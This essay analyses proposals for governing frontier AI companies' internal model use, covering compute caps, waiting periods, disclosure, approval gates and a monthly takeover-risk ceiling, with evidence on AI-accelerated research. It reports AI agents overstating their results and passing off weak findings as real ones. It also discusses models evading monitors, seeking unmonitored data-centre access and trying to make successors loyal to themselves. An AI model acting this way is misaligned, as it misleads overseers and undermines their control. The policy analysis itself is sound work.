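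The two estimates support different limits. A complete halt uses up the lead in time, however many chips the country owns, while a cap on research compute uses up part of the advantage in chips. Suppose a Chinese company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example. An American company with 3.5 times the compute and a 15 percent cap would have about 82 percent as much research compute as its rival. By the square-root relation, its research would be about 90 percent as fast at equal capability. An 18 percent cap would make the two companies' research speeds equal. The 15 percent proposal would therefore shrink the American lead only slowly, if the estimates are right and Chinese companies don't gain from theft or distillation.

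Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace may not delay development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026, and preventing such setbacks would make up for some of the time lost to a limit. This is plausible for OpenAI after a very bad summer, but it is thin evidence for a general rule. A limit would still slow down a company that had avoided such setbacks.

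The paper raises three ways its argument could fail. First, China might pool its compute while the United States could not, because American compute belongs to competing companies. If four of them held equal shares, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a fully pooled Chinese project. Second, export controls on chips might fail, which would shrink the American advantage while American companies were holding back. Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident, for instance if officials underestimated a Chinese model and relaxed the limit too late.

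The second weakness explains why people who want American companies to slow down often want tighter export controls too. Amodei supports both. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November essay asks for three bills to restrain China's AI development. Mowshowitz supports the bills and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

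The China objection is weaker if China can steal American models, because a faster American race then speeds up China too. A year at full speed with poor security could leave the United States with a smaller lead than a slower year in which companies learned to protect their weights. The AI Futures Project considers it possible that the slower course would produce the larger lead at superhuman levels of capability. That depends on companies improving their security during the delay, which neither a compute cap nor a ceiling on training requires.

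## Disclosure and case-by-case approval instead of fixed limits

Some researchers and companies would rather govern internal development without setting numerical limits in advance. A cap on research compute applies equally to harmless and dangerous experiments, and a nine-month lag keeps a well-behaved model out of research for as long as a deceptive one. The mildest alternatives only require companies to report what they do with their internal models. The strictest would restrict a company whenever outside assessors judged its work too risky.

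### Reports on models inside the company

Maheshwari and colleagues, in their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want a developer to write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer would describe its safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue that the model is safe to deploy. It could generally limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. It would share information about threats from its employees mainly with regulators, in confidence.

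A company that made a large jump would therefore have to explain it when staff began using the model, even if no launch was planned. But the company writes the explanation itself, and nobody outside the company has to accept it before work begins.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out in more detail what companies should report. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems the company uses to build models. This includes models that are also on sale. Earlier definitions mostly cover only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a developer could avoid them by releasing a model, even if thousands of copies kept writing the company's training code.

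| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how the model is related to those on sale; the share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring methods; attempts to make the model fool its monitors; results of misalignment tests |
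| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

The share of training changes that a human expert reviews may be the most useful disclosure for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. If it fell from, say, 90 to 10 percent in a year, outsiders would know that people were losing oversight of how the company makes its models, whether or not it had released any.

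Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. This split addresses most concerns about trade secrets. It also reduces the risk that news of a large shift of compute towards internal use will push rivals to speed up their own automated research.

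Companies may also fear that admitting how little supervision a model gets will damage their reputations. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding a worrying practice early is in the company's own interest. That is true of faults a company would want to fix anyway, but less true of a practice that saves it a lot of money.

Their best example of the benefits is David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein had hands-on access, and a written report would probably not have revealed weaknesses its writers didn't know about.

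Neither group asks for the power to block a model. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide to help companies use one kind of report to satisfy three existing legal frameworks, which call for plans and reports. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers can't recommend sensible interventions until they understand how companies use these models.

The American think tank IFP starts with transparency too, but it would also have the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. IFP prefers this conditional approach because researchers still know little about how much automation will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It does not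 propose particular thresholds, so the plan restricts nothing until someone sets them.

Reports also go out of date quickly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. A company that finished a better model every month could go through two or three in that time. Requiring new test scores after a major update helps, but someone has to decide which updates are major, and the company will usually know about an update before anyone else does.

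### Regulating the company

Any rule on internal development also has to specify whom it applies to. Most proposals base this on a property of the model, usually the compute used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead cover the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, identified by something like their annual spending on compute or on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change too fast for regulators to write rules for each one.

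Their main example of a failed trigger is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Anthropic's later disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports the same criticism of compute thresholds.

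Automated research makes the problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, and then trains a new model with that design using too little compute to reach the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the rule covers the new model because a covered model helped to invent it. It would also have to decide whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work, or if the new model discovers another design that is used to train a third model. The legislature wouldn't have to answer these questions if the rule covered the company, because all of the models belong to the same developer.

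The rule can also cover activities that no test of a single model would capture. The paper mentions how a company handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety-critical systems. Even a start-up with no product on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence, would come under the rule once it spent enough.

The choice of trigger doesn't determine what companies must then do. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their structure would suit anything from light to strict requirements, and they don't endorse a specific one. A legislature could use it to impose a duty to report, a waiting period or a compute cap. For now, they want regulation mainly to produce evidence, so that the government and the public can understand the risks before models become clearly dangerous.

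A spending threshold would miss a small group that stole a frontier model, or a company that found a very cheap way to build one. Anthropic's June 2026 framework combined spending and compute thresholds, but its duties applied only to companies that met both. A large developer that learned to train strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP would have escaped it, which is the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

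### Approval before staff may use a model

OpenAI goes beyond reporting by requiring approval at two points. Under the system it described in November 2026, a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

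OpenAI's first review comes at the same point as a waiting period, but how long the model waits depends on evidence. annawang notes that a wait could last either a set number of days or until the developer meets some condition, and chooses a set number of days. Under OpenAI's system, a model could in principle pass quickly and start work at once, or it might never pass. Like Amodei's release gate, the reviews do not limit the size of the step. OpenAI also runs the process itself, while its own researchers are waiting for the model.

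The quality of the evidence is a further difficulty. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. In them, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Although an aircraft maker can reuse much of what it learned from its last aircraft, an AI developer can't assume that a safeguard that worked on one model will work on a more capable one.

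Anthropic's Evan Hubinger argued in November 2026 for blocking internal deployment on the basis of a risk assessment. A model that failed the assessment would stay out of use however long it had waited. Internal deployment is a sensible point for such a veto because that is when a model gets access to the company's code and can begin to shape its successor.

Amodei proposes giving the government power to block training or internal deployment, which would put a version of this approach into law. Under the proposal as Lifland quotes it, a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process for any decision to block, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

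### A ceiling on risk per month

The strictest proposal calls for continuous assessment of the whole company. In August 2026, along with its lag and compute rules, the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a given period.

The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access. For each company, they would estimate the chance that its operations in the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. They would have to estimate this in advance because nobody could learn from a takeover afterwards. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average was over the limit could slow down, monitor its models better or withdraw a dangerous one.

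To show how a limit might be set, the group assumes, for illustration, that AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It supposes that racing through this period at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of takeover, and that the regime could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, it arrives at an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

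The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. Let *p* be the risk in each, and assume that the risks are independent. The world then gets through the whole period without a takeover with probability (1 − *p*)^54, which has to equal 60 percent:

(1 − *p*)^54 = 0.60

*p* = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094

This is 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent. (Dividing 40 by 54 gives 0.74 percent, which is a little low because it counts a takeover more than once.) The same formula turns the 75 percent risk at full speed into about 2.5 percent per company-month, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than 60 percent. The group expects less danger in the early months than in later ones, so it would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

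The total risk depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how many companies take part. The calculation uses the length of a full-speed takeoff, but the regime is supposed to slow the takeoff down. If the period grew to 30 months, three companies each running a risk of 0.94 percent a month would produce a total risk of about 57 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly average of about 0.57 percent. Over the original 18 months, adding a fourth company would raise the total from 40 to about 49 percent, even if all four obeyed the rule. A regulator would have to keep adjusting the monthly limit to control the total.

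The AI Futures Project calls its threshold of 1 percent risk per month "enormously high". America's aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group's threshold averages nearly 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to stay below it. They might need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also need internal rules that made someone act on those plans.

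Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. A takeover would probably involve many steps, and governments might lose the power to intervene well before a late marker such as a billion deaths. The group prefers earlier markers, such as the point at which a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres, but admits that these are vaguer and harder to agree on.

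### Judgement or a fixed number

A good risk assessment can distinguish safer work from riskier work in ways that a cap can't. Suppose every company agreed to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but much safer. Under a risk ceiling this would count in their favour, because it would lower each company's estimated risk, but under a compute cap they would get no credit for it. Assessors could also reward a company for keeping its models' reasoning readable, or for limiting what its AI agents may tell one another. If testers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, assessors could insist that the company withdraw it and let safe work continue. These advantages are the best case for Hubinger's approach. The AI Futures Project described them in August and considered a well-run version of the risk ceiling the ideal regime.

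The problem is that the result depends heavily on who makes the estimates and how they are weighted. Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent, and three assessors put a company's risk for next month at 0.3, 0.8 and 2.5 percent. With equal weights the average is 1.2 percent, and the company fails. If the government gives the most pessimistic assessor half as much weight as each of the others, the average drops to 0.94 percent, and the company passes with the same models and safeguards.

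Companies would have strong reasons to press for the second result, and the AI Futures Project doubts it is easy to build an institution that can resist them. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. If an official let a company exceed a compute cap, an investigator could detect it by comparing the company's records with the cap. It is much harder to prove that an assessor who wrote 0.8 percent should have written 1.2 percent.

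An assessment of one company's risk next month can also leave out harm that arises elsewhere or later. A model may be safe when its developer uses it, but competitors could steal or distil it. The assessment also gives a company no credit for research that might solve alignment in two years.

By the start of December, the group opposed relying on assessments for now. Lifland points to the group's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and sees more promise in research compute caps than in Amodei's capability thresholds. This is consistent with the August proposal, which placed the risk ceiling last because that ceiling needed the most preparation.

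Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government the power to block training and internal deployment. He thinks this power has "many huge problems" and that, given the state of the science, contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. His dispute with Amodei is therefore about which tool to rely on most.

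Fixed limits also require judgement. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't precisely define capabilities research, and the size of a company's compute share depends on what auditors count as such research. But classifying a training job is a narrower question than estimating the chance of human disempowerment. Larsen and Dean also argue that safety-based rules would benefit from the same compute accounting as a cap would.

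The effect of case-by-case approval also depends on who has the burden of proof. An assessor might believe there is an 80 percent chance that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but have no way to confirm it. If the developer must show with high confidence that the model is safe, the developer can't use it, and probably can't use any of its successors until the science improves, so approval would work much like a freeze. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, the developer can use it, and the rule stops only the models that testers catch.

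Lifland has the stronger case on what should set the general pace for now. Anthropic's most concrete capability tests no longer detect improvements in its models, and nobody has shown that assessors can tell a 0.5 percent monthly risk from a 2 percent one. Hubinger's veto is more convincing as an addition to a cap than as a replacement for it. Withdrawing a model that has tried to corrupt its successor doesn't require a precise risk estimate, and a compute cap alone would let the company keep using that model.

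### "Pacing" without a working definition

People on both sides of this dispute say they want to pace AI development. Leicht warns that nobody knows what this means or how to do it. Opponents therefore attack supporters for policies those supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that their policies wouldn't bring.

Leicht distinguishes three kinds of restriction on AI development. Input limits reduce the compute or other resources that go into it, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. An increment limit is a speed limit, and OpenAI's reviews are safety gates. A company could pass every gate and still advance as fast as it liked. It could also slow down without meeting any safety standard, and Leicht thinks this might be enough if it gave defenders time to keep up. In Leicht's view, lasting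 control over the pace would require all three restrictions, in sequence.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. According to IFP, the request was general enough to cover many different policies. IFP's own pacing proposal would allow AI to improve much faster than it does today, as long as the riskiest research stayed within limits, while Lifland's would have AI research stop as soon as possible.

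Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, and fears what they will do if nobody has prepared a workable method. They might shut down one or two laboratories, ban the deployment of new models, direct all compute to customers, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is illegal. The export controls of June 2026 were a blunt measure of this kind.

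## How much internal models already speed up AI research

The case for limiting internal use depends on how much a company's own models speed up its research. If they only saved engineers a little time, a limit on public release alone would miss very little. In the second half of 2026, METR studied the speed-up at Anthropic, OpenAI published figures on its own AI agents, and two groups of researchers tested whether agents could carry out research by themselves.

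### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

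Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many tests. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

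The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

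Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump less likely. A regulator who followed only public releases could therefore miss the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it calls this substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

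Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR says it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that. The published data make some acceleration likely, but the factor of two depends heavily on METR's judgement.

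### Faster researchers or more chips

METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause, but a company also needs chips to test ideas before it uses them in a large run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research compute could explain much of what METR attributes to AI. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

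progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is research compute. Research needs both labour to come up with ideas and compute to test them.

If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive and their compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But the researchers now have twice as many experiments ready to run, so the company has good reason to double their compute as well. Doubling compute speeds up progress by another factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a total speedup of exactly 2. Without the extra compute, AI would have to make the researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

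The exponents also assign 55 percent of the credit to labour and 45 percent to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the speed-up to AI and 36 percent to compute. The remaining 20 percent is still due to other causes.

Tadepalli concludes that the analysis favours rules that restrict research compute. In the example, holding compute at its original level would have kept the speed-up to 1.46. Banning AI assistance entirely but leaving the company its extra chips would have kept it to 1.37. The compute limit is almost as effective, and enforcing it doesn't require finding out which model wrote which code.

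The two estimates of AI's share may be more compatible than they look. In Tadepalli's account, the company adds compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. AI could therefore be responsible for 80 percent of the speed-up if the extra compute counts as one of its effects, and for 44 percent if it doesn't.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and public records neither confirm nor refute that inference. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, but that total includes the cost of serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

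AI's share of the credit also depends on the price of extra compute. Tadepalli assumes a constant price but concedes that this is probably wrong, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company adds fewer of them and AI's share rises. But the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute to bring that share back up to 80 percent.

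### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

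Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that runs models and serves them to users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increases don't measure model improvement alone. If researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The success rate could also understate the improvement if researchers now give agents harder work.

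The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Heavy use doesn't prove that research is faster, but OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount.

Greenblatt's formula can roughly convert these answers into changes in research speed. Losing 30 percent of compute would slow research to 0.7^0.45, or about 85 percent, of its previous pace, and losing 40 percent of labour would slow it to 0.6^0.55, or about 76 percent. Agents would have to speed up research by about 17 and 32 percent respectively to make up for these losses. These are answers to a hypothetical question at one company, but they suggest an effect much smaller than a doubling. They are also far below the figure from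 informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

### Two tests of invention

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, as one in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models Epoch tested had never seen the paper that introduced the method. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and Epoch compared their best results with the human method's.

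OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of models' ability to invent methods.

The test covers a single method, and Epoch chose one that had worked. Most human ideas fail, so a team of people with the same budget might also have fallen well short. For a company that wants to delegate whole projects, the inflated write-ups are perhaps more worrying, because someone still has to check whether the reported discovery is real.

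In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents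 responded by adding caveats. They finished early, with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a slight bias would not lower a good conference paper's score to 1 out of 6.

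The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since February, so the agents in the main experiment were weaker than those the company was already using. But newer public models have some of the same faults. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The unreleased models may be better at this, but METR did not test them.

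### How a company can speed up without automated invention

The two sets of results fit together if agents are very fast at some parts of research and poor at others. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

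In a hypothetical ten-day project, programming, running and monitoring the experiments takes six days, and choosing what to test and interpreting the results takes four. If agents make the first part 12 times as fast, it takes half a day, and the whole project takes four and a half. The researchers can truthfully say that AI makes them 12 times as fast at most of their work, but they finish the project only 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, they would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

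When experiments are quick to program, running more of them can also partly make up for an agent's poor judgement. A researcher who needed two days to program each idea could test only the most promising few, but can now have agents test dozens and keep whatever works. This can produce a better model sooner even if the agents come up with none of the ideas.

The distinction between specified work and invention may not last. A company can grade part of invention by scoring each new training method on how much it improves a small model. These scores are not enough on their own, because a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one, and someone has to decide what is worth improving. But if agents can run enough experiments, they might need less than a human researcher does of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

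Outsiders may get little warning. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that even public models' research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that less than doubled the pace of research. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty, giving a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and describing one above twofold as plausible. METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

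METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

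On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A safety rule works better if it applies once a company expects its models to speed up research, because by the time the company observes the speedup, it has already happened. Measurement is also slow. METR published its findings 12 weeks after its first day at Anthropic, and in that time a company working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in about 24 weeks. But a rule based on expectation relies on the company's own forecasts, and Anthropic redacted much of the data that outsiders would need to check those forecasts.

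More regular disclosure would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The first and third are directly relevant to the dispute over METR's 80 percent figure.

### What a limit on internal use would slow down

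At present, a rule that keeps only the newest model out of research would slow work down only a little, mainly in engineering. The company would go back to the previous model and keep most of the speed-up, which is why forecasters expect a short wait to cause only a modest delay.

Work also moves easily from one model to another. According to OpenAI's September report, the company placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed. These figures cover the models that researchers were training and experimenting on, not the agents that helped them, but a company could respond to a limit on its agents in the same way.

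A nine-month lag or a freeze would remove more of the speed-up because it would also rule out the next-best models. A compute cap would slow research whether people or agents thought of the experiments.

If models learn to choose good questions and interpret the results, the remaining four days in the invented project shrink as well, and its ceiling of 2.5 no longer applies. Labour would then depend on how many copies of a model the company could run, so research compute would determine both *L* and *C* in Greenblatt's formula. A compute cap would therefore slow research much more. Cutting research compute from 64 to 15 percent of the total, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would slow research to about 52 percent of its former pace if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the labour and the number of copies fell in proportion to compute, the same cut would slow it to 23 percent.

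Automated invention would also strengthen the safety argument for a waiting period. As long as people choose the methods, a misaligned model can damage code or data but has little control over the direction of research. A model that invented the next training method could shape its successor in ways developers might not understand. Testing such a model before it does research would be worthwhile even if the wait delayed progress by only a few days. But the older models doing the work in the meantime would have to be trustworthy too.

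## How much delay each kind of limit would cause

Making a company wait 60 days before using a new model for research delays its work by less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra progress the new one would have brought. A cap on research compute slows the work whichever model does it. How much delay either limit causes depends on how much AI speeds up research.

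### A worked example of a 60-day wait

Suppose a new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did. In 60 days with the older model, researchers get through as much work as the new one would have let them do in 60/1.3 days, or about 46. The wait therefore costs about 14 days:

60 × (1 − 1/1.3) ≈ 14.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait delays research by 30 days. The more AI speeds up research, the longer the delay, although a single wait can never cause a delay longer than the wait itself.

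This calculation leaves out how delays compound across model generations. A late model also delays its successors, and if models start to arrive less than 60 days apart, researchers fall more than one model behind.

For now, the delay would probably be closer to 14 days than to 30. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, even taking all AI tools away from the researchers for 60 days would delay progress by only about 25 days. A waiting period takes away only the newest tool, so it would cause a shorter delay.

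Under the same formula, six 14-day waits would cause less delay than the 84 days Häggström estimated. The delay would be about 19 days if each model makes research 1.3 times as fast, and 42 days if each doubles the speed.

### What the forecasters project

Forecasters have used fuller models that include compounding. Lifland measures the delay in reaching two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The other estimates refer more broadly to superintelligence or to the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

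| Limit | When it applies | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | From January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | From January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
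| 14-day wait | Throughout the takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | November 2026 to January 2027 | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | After each new frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | After each new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
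| 15 percent research compute cap | From January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Later milestones are delayed longer because more models have had to wait by then. A 14-day rule delays full automation of AI research by about 14 days, and superintelligence by more than twice that. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a 126-day delay would take about nine 60-day waits if each model made research 1.3 times as fast, or about four if each doubled the speed of research.

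Longer waits also bring diminishing returns. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but it delays superintelligence only 3.4 times as long.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. By Lifland's figures, even a 90-day wait would gain only about five months. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could get closer to a year or two, but it would have to use that power early.

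The six-week pretraining delay has the smallest effect, moving later milestones back by an estimated two or three days. They would have moved back 42 days if all progress had stopped for six weeks and then resumed at its old rate, and not at all if Anthropic could catch up completely. The estimate is close to a complete catch-up, which implies a large algorithmic overhang. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

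### Why a cap acts at once and a wait acts late

In the formula Tadepalli uses, research speed depends directly on research compute, so a cap on that compute slows work as soon as it takes effect, however weak the models are. A waiting period only delays the use of a better model, which doesn't matter much until models do a large part of the research.

Suppose another company finishes model 1 on day 0. Each later model requires the same amount of research, which would take 180 days at the speed the company had before it could use model 1. Each model doubles the speed of research once staff may use it. The last column roughly represents a 15 percent cap, which would about halve the speed of research if labour stayed the same.

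| Model | Finished with no limit | Finished with a 60-day wait | Finished with research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 180 |
| 3 | Day 135 | Day 195 | Day 270 |
| 4 | Day 158 | Day 240 | Day 315 |
| 5 | Day 169 | Day 270 | Day 338 |

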